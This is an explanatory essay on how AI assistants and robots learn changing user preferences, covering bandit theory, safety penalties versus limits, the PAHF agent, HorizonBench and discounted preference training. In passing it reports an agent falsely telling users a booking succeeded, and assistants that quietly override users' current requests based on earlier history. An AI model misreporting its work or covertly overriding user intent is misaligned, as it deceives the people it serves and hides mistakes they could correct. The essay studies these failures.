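Three simple rules do badly here:

- **Asking at regular intervals.** A question every 50 rounds costs at least 20 per 1,000 rounds for as long as the agent works, however much it already knows.
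- **Exploring first and then sticking with the best option found.** However long the exploration lasts, the agent may still end up with the wrong option, and it then keeps that option for good.
- **Thompson sampling.** This popular method picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. A question is never the best action, because it costs 1 and no option has a negative reward. The agent therefore never asks, and picks options at random for ever.

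With each rule, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Information-directed sampling avoids this by giving information a value of its own. In each round, it chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimise:

(expected shortfall in reward)² / expected information gained

The shortfall is measured against the best option. Suppose that acting has an expected shortfall of 0.1 and yields 0.001 units of information, while asking has an expected shortfall of 1.5 and yields 0.25 units. The ratio of squared expected shortfall to information is then lowest if the agent asks with a probability of about 6%. If asking had the same shortfall but yielded only 0.02 units, the ratio would be lowest if the agent didn't ask at all.

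Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret then grows at most in proportion to *T*^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. The guarantee is weak in practice because, with 16 options, the bound drops below the worst possible loss only after about a billion rounds. The method did much better in their simulations, where regret grew roughly in proportion to √*T*.

The human's preferences in this problem never change, which is partly why regular questions look so wasteful. If preferences can drift, old answers become less useful, and occasional questions may remain worth asking indefinitely.

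### Putting a price on violations

The simplest way to combine cost and safety is to add them up:

total = other costs + price × number of violations

Zhang and colleagues use a formula of this kind. It gives a penalty of 100 for each robot action, 10,000 for each call for human help, and another 10,000 if the attempt ends unsafely or without success. In hazardous tasks with a person nearby, GPT-4o finished safely in 88% of attempts and GPT-4o mini in 44%. But GPT-4o had the higher average total penalty, 10,750 compared with 5,800, because it often called for help, sometimes several times in one attempt. If the penalty per call had been 4,500 and everything else unchanged, GPT-4o would have had the lower total. The penalties are questionable because a call adds as much as the failure it is supposed to prevent, so even perfect help could not lower the total.

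So far in the meal robot example, one violation has counted as much as 10 hand-overs. The next table changes only this weight and keeps the behaviour of four assistants fixed. The second assistant is the averaging learner, and the third acts as the mix-aware oracle did when the weight was 10.

| Assistant | Hand-overs | Violations | Total at price 2 | Total at price 10 | Total at price 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
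| Always serves | 0 | 225 | 450 | 2,250 | 22,500 |
| Averages all its data | 416 | 58.6 | 533 | 1,002 | 6,276 |
| Switches at the change | 500 | 25 | 550 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Always hands over | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a penalty of 2 per violation, the assistants rank in the order shown in the table, and with a penalty of 100 the order is reversed. At the lower penalty, the slow learner even beats the assistant that switches at once. When 40% of users have an allergy, the average loss from serving is then only 0.8, so a robot benefits from failing to notice the change.

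The mix-aware oracle would serve everyone if the weight on each violation were below 2.5, switch when the user mix changes if it were between 2.5 and 20, and hand over everyone if it were above 20. The near tie between the averaging learner and "always hand over" also depended on this weight. At a weight of 9, the learner's total would be 57 lower than that of "always hand over", and at 11 it would be 61 higher.

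A learner could also adjust its threshold to the weight given to a violation. At a weight of 2, it would hand over only if its estimate were above 50%, so it would serve throughout. At a weight of 100, a starting estimate of 5% would already be above the threshold, so the learner would hand over from the first round and never collect any data.

### Setting a limit instead

A designer can also cap violations and minimise other losses, such as hand-overs, within that cap. If the care home accepts an expected total of 20 violations and, unrealistically, knows both allergic shares in advance, the plan with the fewest hand-overs is again to serve 400 of the first 500 users and nobody afterwards. Allowing one more violation would save 20 hand-overs, so the cap implies that one violation is as bad as 20 hand-overs.

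But a penalty of 20 per violation doesn't reproduce this plan. At exactly 20, serving and handing over are equally good in the first half, so the robot has no reason to serve 400 users rather than none or all 500. With any lower penalty it would serve all 500, and with any higher penalty it would serve none.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that prices can fail more badly than this. Three points from one of their examples, multiplied by ten, give these choices:

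| Option | Violations | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 0 |

With a limit of 6 violations, B is the best of the three. But B has a lower total than A only if the price is below ⅓, and a lower total than C only if it is above 2, so B never has the lowest total at any price. Choosing C with 60% probability and A otherwise would do better still, averaging 6 violations and other costs of 4. That is acceptable only if the limit applies to the average, because C exceeds the limit every time it is chosen.

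Their other arguments are practical. A penalty doesn't specify the result it is meant to achieve, so developers may have to train a model repeatedly to find one that works. In an example about reducing a neural network's size, this took seven training runs. In reinforcement learning, according to *CSPO* (2026), penalties often have to be large, which can make the learner too cautious. A limit is also easier to audit. Anyone can check whether a robot stayed below 20 violations, whereas lowering the penalty from 10 to 8 can look like routine tuning.

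One alternative is to let the price adjust itself until the limit holds:

new price = max(0, old price + step × (violations − limit))

The penalty for violations rises while they exceed the limit and falls while they are below it. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) also uses a penalty to enforce a limit, in this case on human effort, by looking for a penalty per help request that keeps the number of interventions within a budget.

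One weakness of limits is that the robot gets no credit for preventing further violations once it is below the limit, so 20 reactions count as no worse than one. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit softer preferences better. They also point out that a model can meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data, which is a serious weakness when users change.

### Reporting both numbers

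Researchers can also plot violations against hand-overs instead of combining them into one total. One assistant dominates another if it has no more of either and fewer of at least one. For example, the assistant that switches at the change dominates a robot with 520 hand-overs and 54 violations, so the care home can reject the robot without agreeing on what a violation is worth. None of the four assistants in the price table dominates another, so choosing between them still requires that judgement. For published experiments, the separate numbers are more useful than a total because readers can apply their own prices.

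### Whose price counts

Choosing how much weight to give a violation is harder when the violation and the cost of avoiding it fall on different people. Suppose a resident wants peanut sauce and a neighbour at the same table has a severe allergy. If the robot hands the request to a carer, the resident has to wait and the carer has to deal with it. If the robot serves the sauce, the neighbour may have a reaction. A resident who thought only of their own convenience would give that reaction no weight. The neighbour, who doesn't have to wait, might give it so much weight that nobody ever got peanut sauce.

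*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) explains that the parties to a contract tend to ignore costs that fall on others. Rules that protect outsiders therefore usually have to be mandatory, because the parties would set aside a default. By this reasoning, a safety setting that the resident can switch off would not protect the neighbour.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported generative AI incidents harmed people or groups who were not using the system. This does not show how often assistive robots harm bystanders, but it is a reason not to measure safety through users alone. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) likewise argues against building agents with "single-minded loyalty" and for having them consider a broader range of interests.

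*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) turns this concern into a formal limit. The system maximises the weighted average of everyone's satisfaction, but for each person *n* it must also meet a condition:

average satisfaction of everyone else ≥ their average under a reference policy − *b*ₙ

Here *b*ₙ is the largest average loss that serving person *n* may cause the others. Because the condition limits only the average, it can still permit serious harm to one person. In a home with 100 equally weighted residents, a loss of 50 to the neighbour lowers the average of the other 99 by only about 0.5.

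A limit on the risk to each bystander would protect the neighbour better, and the care home or a regulator would have to set it. Residents could have more say over risks to themselves, since they bear both the wait and the reaction, but others would still need to help decide how much weight to give the carers' time.

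## Why a learner may never notice the change

Kate's agent only found out that she had switched from tea to coffee because she complained. If she had drunk the tea without comment, the agent would have kept bringing it. Its note that she preferred tea was a stale belief, meaning a confident estimate that drift has made wrong. Some learners correct stale beliefs slowly because they give old data too much weight. Others never correct them because they never receive evidence of the change.

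### From a correct belief to a permanent mistake

Take an agent that can ask its users questions but gets no feedback after it acts. Four premises are enough to make its mistake permanent:

1. The agent learns about a preference only by asking.
2. It asks only when it is unsure.
3. Past success has made it sure.
4. Drift does not make it less sure.

Once an agent is confident about a user's preference, it stops asking, so it never gets the answer that would correct it if the preference changes. This can happen even to a well-designed agent, because it is right to become confident when the user keeps giving the same answer, and few people want a robot that asks about their favourite drink every morning.

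Any remedy has to make at least one of the premises false:

| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The agent learns only by asking | Users correct it after it acts |
| It asks only when it is unsure | It asks at random now and then, however sure it is |
| Past success has made it sure | Old successes lose weight, so it never becomes fully sure |
| Drift does not make it less sure | A drift detector lowers its confidence when something seems to have changed |

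Christiano's oversight scheme relies on random checks that don't depend on how confident the learner is. Suppose an assistant asks the user a question in 3% of rounds, chosen at random. After a preference changes, it makes about 32 mistakes on average before the next question.

Agents built on language models often fail to check an assumption even when checking is easy. *BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) tested agents with web search on requests for recommendations where a recent event, such as a museum's temporary closure, had ruled out the obvious choice. Even at high reasoning effort, performance was up to 27.5 points lower when the request didn't mention the event than when the question was about the event itself. More than half of the failures occurred because the agent did not search directly for whether the relevant fact had changed. These were changes in the world, not in anyone's preferences,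 and the agents could look them up. An agent that has to interrupt a person to check has more reason to skip the check.

### Questions before the action, corrections after it

In February 2026, Liang and colleagues, at Meta and Princeton, presented an agent that makes the first premise false. They call the method Personalized Agents from Human Feedback, or PAHF. Each task has three steps:

1. **Before the action.** The agent searches its memory for notes similar to the request and the scene. If the request is ambiguous and no note settles it, the agent asks the user and stores the answer.
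2. **The action.** The agent chooses an action based on the request, the notes it found and any answer it has just received.
3. **After the action.** If the action was wrong, the user corrects it. A language model judges whether the reply contains personal information and, if so, turns it into a short note. The agent merges this with the most similar existing note, or adds it separately if no existing note is similar enough.

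The agent can fill gaps that it notices in its memory by asking the user questions. User corrections also fix notes that the agent has no reason to doubt, because the user corrects the agent regardless of how confident it is.

This works only if the merge removes the old preference. The language model is instructed to write one coherent summary that incorporates both the existing memory and the new information. In the example Liang and colleagues give, the new preference replaces the old one, and a note about herbal tea becomes a note that the user's favourite is now coffee. But a summary that kept both drinks would also follow the instruction. If the agent classed the two notes as too dissimilar to merge, it would store them side by side, and a later search could return either.

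### How many mistakes the theory allows

Liang and colleagues prove that an agent sometimes needs feedback after it acts. In their setting, preferences change at most *K* times in *T* rounds, and the agent never asks for clarification because it never finds a request ambiguous. If it also ignores feedback after acting, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *T*. If it updates after the first mistake following each change, it makes at most *K* mistakes.

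The proof considers a single change, which is equally likely to come in any round. Suppose tea is the right drink before the change and coffee is right from then on. The requests look the same whenever the change comes, so the agent's behaviour can't depend on the timing. If it brings tea in round *t*, it is wrong with probability *t*/*T*. If it brings coffee, it is wrong with probability (*T* − *t*)/*T*. Even if it always picks the drink that is less likely to be wrong, the total is:

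expected mistakes = (1/*T*) Σ min(*t*, *T* − *t*) ≈ *T*/4

Over 1,000 rounds this comes to 250 mistakes, compared with about 500 on average for an agent that always brings tea and one mistake for an agent that learns from its first correction.

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that no request is ambiguous. Liang and colleagues define a request as ambiguous if even the best available action has at least some fixed probability of being wrong. An agent that knew the change was equally likely in every round would, by round 300, put the chance that it had already happened at 30%, so it should treat the request as ambiguous and ask. The result therefore applies to an agent whose confidence ignores the possibility of drift, as in the fourth premise. Other agents don't strictly need corrections. One that asked at random in 3% of rounds would make about 32 mistakes after the change, however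 long it went on working.

A second result covers agents that never ask. If preferences stay the same but a share *γ* of requests is ambiguous, their mistakes grow in proportion to *γT*. The main theorem combines the two kinds of feedback. If the agent asks *k* questions with *m* possible answers on each ambiguous request, and updates after the first mistake following each change, then:

expected regret = O(*K* + *γT*/*m*ᵏ)

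The O means "at most a constant times", and the regret is the number of mistakes. With 1,000 rounds, four changes, 200 ambiguous requests and two four-option questions per ambiguous request, the upper bound in the proof is 4 + 200/16 = 16.5 mistakes on average. With five questions per ambiguous request, the second term falls from 12.5 to 0.2.

But five questions on each of 200 requests make 1,000 questions, and the theorem's bound includes no penalty for asking them. In their experiments, Liang and colleagues allowed only one question per task to spare the user. With that limit, the bound in this example is 54.

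### Users who don't correct mistakes

The limit of one mistake per change depends on the user correcting every mistake. If users correct each mistake with probability *c*, the agent makes an average of 1/*c* mistakes per change, or 20 if they correct one in 20. If users can't see the mistake, like the simulated users whose booking agent falsely reported success, the agent never learns of the change.

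Asking users clarifying questions may make them less likely to correct a model's answers. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with a language model that either asked clarifying questions or didn't. Some of its answers broke a condition the user had stated. The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. People who had been asked questions were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned the part of the decision the questions had covered.

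This is a problem for the theorem, which adds the benefits of questions and corrections as if neither affected the other. If a question about drinks leads people to trust the drink they get, *c* falls for the preference the agent asked about. Zheng and colleagues did not study repeated use, and people might become more watchful after a few bad experiences.

### Corrections that are wrong or have no effect

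The theorem also assumes that every correction is accurate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a confused user might give incorrect feedback, and that their agent has no explicit way to handle it. A wrong correction after a real mistake delays the repair. A wrong complaint about a correct action does more damage, because it gives the agent a false belief when nothing has changed. If users wrongly complain about 1% of correct actions, the agent gets about ten false corrections in 1,000 rounds, and each can cause at least one further mistake. These mistakes accumulate as long as the agent works, so the number of changes no longer limits them.

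Even an accurate instruction may have no effect. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes assistants whose accumulated picture of a user overrides the user's current request. In one of the studies, all six models kept to positions based on the earlier conversation, though they differed in whether and how this changed their behaviour.

In an experiment with 360 people, Yang compared two ways an assistant can resist. When it wrote a letter asking for a suspension, 75% of participants sent the letter, including 11 who said they ultimately wanted to cancel. Fewer people completed the task when the assistant resisted openly, but the letters they sent matched their wishes. Open resistance is more annoying, but it at least shows users that there is something to correct.

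The last assumption is that a mistake can be undone and doesn't affect later rounds. The theorem counts a wrong drink and an allergic reaction as one mistake each. One mistake per change is an excellent result if the mistake is a wrong drink, but if it is an allergic reaction, somebody in the care home could go to hospital after every change.

The limit also fails for the meal robot for a statistical reason. One allergic reaction doesn't show that the mix of users has changed, because one meal in 20 caused a reaction even before the new residents arrived. The robot needs several reactions to detect the change, whereas one complaint from Kate is enough to show that the note about her is wrong.

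### The test before and after a change

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on household tasks for 40 simulated users and online shopping for 20. Language models played the users, but a fixed rule judged the purchases. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

In the household tasks, the agent had to pick the right object or put something in the right place. Each user had preferences in nine categories, such as drinks, snacks and storage, with exceptions for particular situations. The preferences were deliberately unusual so that the agent couldn't rely on common sense. In the shopping tasks, the agent chose one of three products or bought nothing. A product was acceptable only if all its features were acceptable, and many of the wrong options had just one unsuitable feature.

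The test had four phases, each with 30 household tasks or 45 shopping tasks per user:

1. The agent starts with an empty memory and learns from feedback over several passes through the tasks.
2. It faces new tasks without feedback.
3. The users' preferences change, and the agent goes through the tasks from phase 1 again, with feedback.
4. It faces new tasks under the new preferences, without feedback.

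In the household tasks, the change inverted the reasoning behind each user's preferences. A user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy, to help them rest, now wanted an energy drink to wake up. In the shopping tasks, the change reshuffled which features each user liked. The table gives success rates in the two phases without feedback.

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
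|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Questions and corrections (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The paper's text presents 67.9% and 70.5% as household results after the change, but its tables consistently put them before it, as here.

The agent that could only ask questions behaved much as the four premises imply. Once it was confident in its notes, it rarely asked, and in the household tasks it ended up 9.1 points below an agent with no memory. The change had inverted the users' reasoning, so the agent's old notes led it to the wrong answer more often than guessing would have.

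But part of that difference comes from the baseline. The agent with no memory improved by 12.5 points after the change, so the new household preferences were probably easier to guess. An energy drink is a more obvious choice for a drowsy person than herbal tea. If the baseline had stayed at 32.3%, the agent with stale notes would still have scored slightly higher.

In the shopping tasks, the same agent scored 29 points above the baseline after the change. This may not mean the agent adapted, because all three agents with a memory scored 22 to 29 points higher than before the change, while the agent without one stayed level. The later tasks may have been easier for an agent with notes, even partly outdated ones.

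Comparing the questions-only agent with PAHF is more informative, because both faced the same tasks with the same kind of memory. In the household tasks, it was 16.4 points behind PAHF before the change and 33.1 points behind afterwards. In the shopping tasks, the gap grew from 6.9 to 14.3 points. The lack of corrections therefore lowered the agent's score about twice as much after the change in both domains, although the agent fell below the baseline in only one.

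The contrast between the domains also appeared with other models. When GPT-4.1 ran the agent, questions alone led to 35.1% in the household tasks after the change, compared with 44.8% for no memory, and to 59.0% in the shopping tasks, compared with 14.9%. When GPT-4.1 played the users instead, questions alone led to 30.4% in the household tasks, compared with 42.7% for no memory, and to 55.0% in the shopping tasks, compared with 26.3%.

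Nearly all of the recovery came from corrections. After the change, PAHF was only 0.5 points better than the agent with corrections alone in the household tasks, well within the margin of error, and 3.4 points better in the shopping tasks. Questions helped most clearly at the very beginning, when agents that could ask avoided many early mistakes.

PAHF nearly regained its earlier household performance, but it was still wrong in 31% of tasks, while an oracle would have been wrong in none. One correction per change wasn't enough, because a single change affected preferences in nine categories, each with its own exceptions. A correction about drinks doesn't show where the user now wants the plates, so the theorem's *K* would have to count each preference separately. The model's ability matters too, since PAHF was right in 78.8% of tasks after the change when it ran on GPT-4.1.

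Real users may also be less likely than simulated ones to announce that their preferences have changed. In one published conversation, the simulated user explains that it has changed its mind and now wants coffee instead of herbal tea. A real person might make the coffee without telling the assistant. The published results aren't broken down by kind of preference, so they don't show whether an outdated belief about an allergy would have lasted as long as one about a drink.

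### Changes that users never state

People often mention an event in their lives without saying what it means for their preferences. In an example by Li and colleagues, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but says nothing about wanting a different style. Later, she asks whether being liked matters more than being respected. An assistant that replies with more questions correctly remembers her old preference but hasn't recognised that it changed.

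The HorizonBench benchmark contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with a six-month conversation history. For each question, the model has to choose the most suitable of five replies. If a preference has changed since the user first expressed it, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, but stale beliefs did not necessarily cause its errors. On average, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers fit the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly. Accuracy was on average only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. The questions were also hard by design, because Li and colleagues kept only those that five models had got wrong without seeing the history.

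In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and removed everything from the history except the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. GPT-6 Astra was right 27.0% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points respectively. Forgetting can't explain the models' errors, because the relevant conversations were in their input. They were much better at using a change the user had stated than at inferring one that was only implied.

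Better memory search didn't solve this. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size. A conversation about a promotion has few words in common with a question about being liked. An agent that was told to record changed preferences as it took notes from the relevant conversations answered correctly only 21.5% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 42.0% with Gemini 4 Argon.

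PAHF would probably have the same difficulty. It also finds notes by their similarity to the request, and it writes notes only from answers and corrections. If Kate mentioned in passing that she had started a night job, PAHF might never record it.

In a check, at least two of the three human judges picked the intended new preference on 87% of 60 questions after reading about the old preference and the event, but they knew they were choosing a new preference. In the survey of real people that the benchmark is based on, only 17.5% of events came with large shifts in several related preferences. An assistant that rewrote its notes after every new job or house move would therefore often replace a correct belief with a wrong one.

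A life event is a better reason to doubt a note about the user than to replace it. After hearing about the promotion, an assistant could become less sure of its note and ask the user at the next suitable moment, which would make the fourth premise false. HorizonBench doesn't test this, because the models have to choose a reply and can't ask questions.

Language models can detect some unannounced changes quickly. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to track which of four age groups the model took the user to be in. When one user replaced another mid-conversation, the model's estimate changed at once if the first user had announced the switch, and usually within one or two turns otherwise. A change of user like this is easier to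 detect than the chief executive's promotion, because every message from the new user can reveal something about their age, while she might phrase her questions exactly as she did before. The probes also show only that the model's internal estimate changed, not that it would have treated the new user differently.

### A fall in allergies that the robot cannot see

In the main scenario, the meal robot is serving when the share of allergic users rises, so every meal gives it evidence. Now suppose the changes happen in the opposite order. For 500 rounds, 40% of users have an undisclosed allergy. The robot starts with this correct estimate and hands over every request. Then the share falls to 5%, perhaps because some residents move away. Serving would now cost 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per round on average, but the robot continues to hand over at a cost of 1:

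extra cost per round = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The robot learns about allergies only by serving people. It serves nobody, so its estimate stays at 40% indefinitely. The table compares the two directions for the learner that averages all its data.

| | Share rises from 5% to 40% | Share falls from 40% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot is doing at the time | Serving | Handing over |
| Evidence from each round | Whether one user is allergic | None |
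| Extra cost per round until it adapts | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rounds until it adapts | 84 | Never |
| Violations before it adapts | About 34 | 0 |

After the rise, the home's total loss is 252 higher than if the robot had switched immediately. After the fall, the extra loss reaches 252 in 504 rounds and keeps growing, to 5,000 after 10,000 rounds. Recovery time is the number of rounds an assistant needs after a change to come back within a stated distance of the oracle. For any distance below 0.5 per round, this robot's recovery time after the fall is infinite.

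The usual statistics wouldn't reveal the problem. The robot has no violations, while the mix-aware oracle would have about 25 in the first 500 rounds after the fall. The robot's static regret also stays at zero for 3,000 rounds after the fall, because always handing over remains the best fixed policy for that long. Over the whole period, always handing over has a total loss of 500 + *n*, where *n* is the number of rounds since the fall, and always serving has a total loss of 2,000 + 0.5*n*.

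If the penalty were above 20 per violation, the robot would be right to stay cautious even after the fall, and the home would lose nothing from the robot's wrong estimate.

The robot can get stuck in the same way even without drift. Suppose it starts with no data and the share of allergic users stays at 5%. One allergic user among the first nine is enough to make it stop serving permanently, and the probability of this is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

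### Apple tasting

Learning theorists call this kind of problem apple tasting, because you have to bite into an apple to find out whether it is good. *Apple Tasting* (2023) describes it as a game. In each round, an adversary picks a case and its true label, 0 or 1, and shows the learner only the case. The learner predicts the label, but sees the true label only if it predicts 1. For the meal robot, predicting 1 means judging that a user can eat the meal safely and serving it, while predicting 0 means handing over.

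In this theory, a set of candidate rules is learnable with this feedback if some algorithm's expected regret against the best rule in the set grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever cases the adversary picks. When one of the rules is always right, the number of mistakes is used instead of regret.

One-sided feedback therefore doesn't make learning impossible in general. But an algorithm with this guarantee may have to predict 1 before it believes that 1 is correct, in order to find out whether it is. The meal robot's rule never does this.

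In one care home the allergic share stays at 40%, and in another it falls to 5%. A robot that hands over every request receives exactly the same data in both homes, so it has to behave the same way in both. This is right in the first home but loses 0.5 per round in the second. Liang and colleagues use the same step in their proof that corrections are necessary, where the agent can't distinguish an early change of preference from a late one. Their agent must choose to ask a question to get the evidence it provides, just as the robot must choose to serve a meal.

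A learner might do better if it could choose the order of its cases. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that picks each case from a known pool and, again, gets no feedback after predicting 0. A set of rules is learnable here if the smallest number of mistakes that an algorithm can guarantee on *n* cases grows more slowly than *n*, and not learnable if it grows at least in proportion to *n*. A care home robot that could choose the order could begin with the residents who seem least likely to have an allergy. Choosing would not help a robot that hands over every resident it picks, because it would still get no feedback.

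Both papers count all mistakes equally, so an unnecessary hand-over counts as much as an allergic reaction. By that measure, the robot should serve everyone as long as fewer than half of the users have an allergy, so it should already have been serving when the share was 40%. The care home's penalties set the threshold at 10%, because a reaction there is far worse than a wait for a carer. These penalties also make it harder to justify serving a meal just to update the robot's estimate, since that meal may make somebody ill.

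## How old evidence slows relearning

The averaging meal robot needs 84 rounds to react to the jump in allergies, although every meal it serves brings fresh evidence.

### Where the 84 rounds come from

In the first 500 rounds, the robot serves 500 people and 25 of them react, on average. After *n* more rounds at 40%, its estimate of the allergic share is:

(25 + 0.4*n*) / (500 + *n*)

The robot hands over once this exceeds 10%, which requires 0.3*n* > 25. That takes 84 rounds, and by then about 34 of the new users have reacted. More generally, suppose the robot has *N* old rounds at a share *p*₀, the share rises to *p*₁, and the threshold is *h*. Then:

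rounds needed = *N* × (*h* − *p*₀) / (*p*₁ − *h*)

The delay grows in proportion to the robot's experience. After 5,000 quiet rounds, the robot would need 834 more to adapt, and about 334 people would react in that time. Smaller changes also take longer to notice. If the share rose only to 15%, the robot would need just over 500 rounds.

The extra loss compared with handing over is about 250 in both cases, from 84 rounds at 3 each or 500 rounds at 0.5 each. The two match because the estimate passes 10% exactly when ten times the number of reactions exceeds the number of people served, which is when serving has lost more in total than handing everyone over would have. The averaging robot therefore switches to handing over only after it has lost everything it had saved, so its total loss is close to that of always handing over.

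### A shorter memory and its false alarms

Now suppose the robot uses only the last 50 people it served. Before the change, 2.5 of them are allergic on average. Each round after the change replaces an old result with a new one, so after *n* rounds the window contains 2.5 + 0.35*n* reactions on average. This exceeds 5, or 10% of the window, after 8 rounds and about 3 violations. Regret against the mix-aware oracle falls from 252 to 24.

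However, chance matters more in a small sample. If the true share is 5%, a full window of 50 contains six or more reactions about 4% of the time.

| What the robot remembers | Rounds until it adapts | Violations before it adapts | Chance of being over the threshold before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 served | 8 | 3.2 | 3.8% |
| Last 100 served | 15 | 6.0 | 1.1% |
| Last 200 served | 29 | 11.6 | 0.1% |
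| All 500 served | 84 | 33.6 | Below 0.001% |

The last column gives the chance of a false alarm at a single moment, but with one-sided feedback a false alarm is permanent. By a standard approximation for moving counts, a robot with a full window of 50 has about a two in three chance of stopping wrongly within the first 500 rounds.

The calculation with average counts does not show this. On average, false alarms add roughly 100 to the total before the change, which offsets nearly half of the reduction from the short window afterwards. In this scenario, a robot that has stopped too early at least spares the new residents.

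### Windows, discounts and restarts

A sliding window treats recent results equally and ignores the rest. Discounting is smoother. It multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor *γ*, slightly below 1, each time a new one arrives. If *x*ₛ is the result of round *s*, the estimate in round *t* is:

Σ *γ*^(*t* − *s*) *x*ₛ / Σ *γ*^(*t* − *s*)

Both sums cover only the rounds in which the learner chose the option in question. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − *γ*), so a discount of 0.98 corresponds to a memory of about 50 results. With this discount, the meal robot would also adapt after 8 rounds. A third method, restarting, deletes everything at fixed intervals or whenever an alarm goes off.

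Discounting alone would not free a robot that has stopped serving. It shrinks the weight of every old result by the same factor, which leaves their average where it was. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed learners that avoid this trap by adding a bonus for uncertainty. Their sliding-window version scores each option as follows:

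recent average reward + *B* √(*ξ* log min(*t*, *τ*) / *n*)

Here *τ* is the length of the window in rounds, *n* is how often the learner chose this option within it, *B* is the largest possible reward and *ξ* is a constant. The window covers all rounds, including those in which the learner chose something else. If the learner stops choosing an option, its earlier choices of that option gradually drop out of the window, so *n* falls and the bonus rises until the learner tries the option again. For the meal robot, this would mean serving someone partly to learn how the choice turns out.

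One of their simulations shows how keeping old data can slow relearning. Three options paid off with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 40%. The third option rose to 90% in round 3,000 and fell back to 40% in round 5,000. UCB1, which keeps all its data, reacted quickly to the rise because it had rarely tried the third option, so its estimate for that option was still uncertain. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first option. The arithmetic is the same as in the care home. An average over 2,000 rounds at 90% needs another 8,000 rounds at 40% to fall to 50%, and only 5,000 rounds remained. The discounted and sliding-window versions both switched much sooner.

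The right amount of forgetting depends on how often things change. For rewards between 0 and 1 and *K* changes in *T* rounds, Garivier and Moulines recommend a window of 2√(*T* log *T* / *K*), which is about 166 rounds for one change in 1,000. Setting the window this way requires knowing *T* and *K* beforehand, or at least guessing them well.

### Regret that no learner can avoid

Even perfect tuning leaves some regret. Garivier and Moulines prove a lower bound by comparing two worlds. In one of them nothing changes. In the other, an option that used to be inferior becomes the best for a single stretch of time, which could come anywhere in the run. A learner that seldom tries this option will probably miss the stretch, because until it tries the option, the two worlds look identical. For some constant *C*, the two regrets are linked:

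regret with the change ≥ *C* × *T* / regret without the change

A learner that does very well when nothing changes must therefore do badly when something does. UCB1's regret in an unchanging world grows with log *T*, so its regret after a change can be as large as *T* / log *T*. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these regrets are about 14 and 72,000. The best compromise is regret of order √*T* in both cases, or about 1,000 here. The discounted and sliding-window learners match this rate apart from logarithmic factors.

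These results assume that the number of changes stays limited. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total variation *V* instead, however many changes there are. With *A* options, they prove that the worst-case regret of any learner is at least of order:

(*AV*)^(1/3) *T*^(2/3)

An example with 1,000 rounds and *V* = 1 illustrates the idea behind the proof. The rounds are split into ten batches of 100, and in each batch one option chosen at random is better than the others by 0.1. The ten changes use up the budget of 1. A hundred noisy results are too few to identify an advantage of 0.1 reliably, and whatever the learner has found out is useless in the next batch. The learner loses about 100 × 0.1 = 10 per batch, or about 100 in total, which is 1,000^(2/3). Without drift, the comparable figure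 is √1,000, or about 32.

Besbes and colleagues also show that restarts come close to this limit. Their algorithm, Rexp3, runs a standard bandit method and discards what it has learned at regular intervals. With two options, 1,000 rounds and *V* = 1, it restarts about every 112 rounds. In simulations with two options whose rewards rose and fell in waves, regret grew roughly as *T*^0.70, close to the theoretical *T*^0.67. When *V* grows in proportion to *T*, regret must too, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

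They describe the underlying problem as a tension between remembering and forgetting. Keeping more observations makes the estimate less noisy but more likely to be out of date. The bounds assume the learner may try any option, so a care home that refuses risky trials should expect to do worse than these rates.

### Discounting old opinions in a training set

Developers can also build forgetting into the training of a language model before they release it. The usual starting point is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses so that it comes to favour the one people preferred. DPO treats a comparison from three years ago like one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, describe a variant that dates from 2024, NS-DPO, which discounts each comparison by its age:

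loss = −Σ *γ*^(*T* − *t*ᵢ − 1) log σ(*h*ᵢ)

Here *t*ᵢ is the time of comparison *i*, *T* is the present, and *h*ᵢ measures how much more the model favours the preferred response than it did before training. The function σ turns *h*ᵢ into a probability. With *γ* = 0.95, the latest comparison has a weight of 1, one from ten steps earlier 0.60, and one from fifty steps earlier 0.08.

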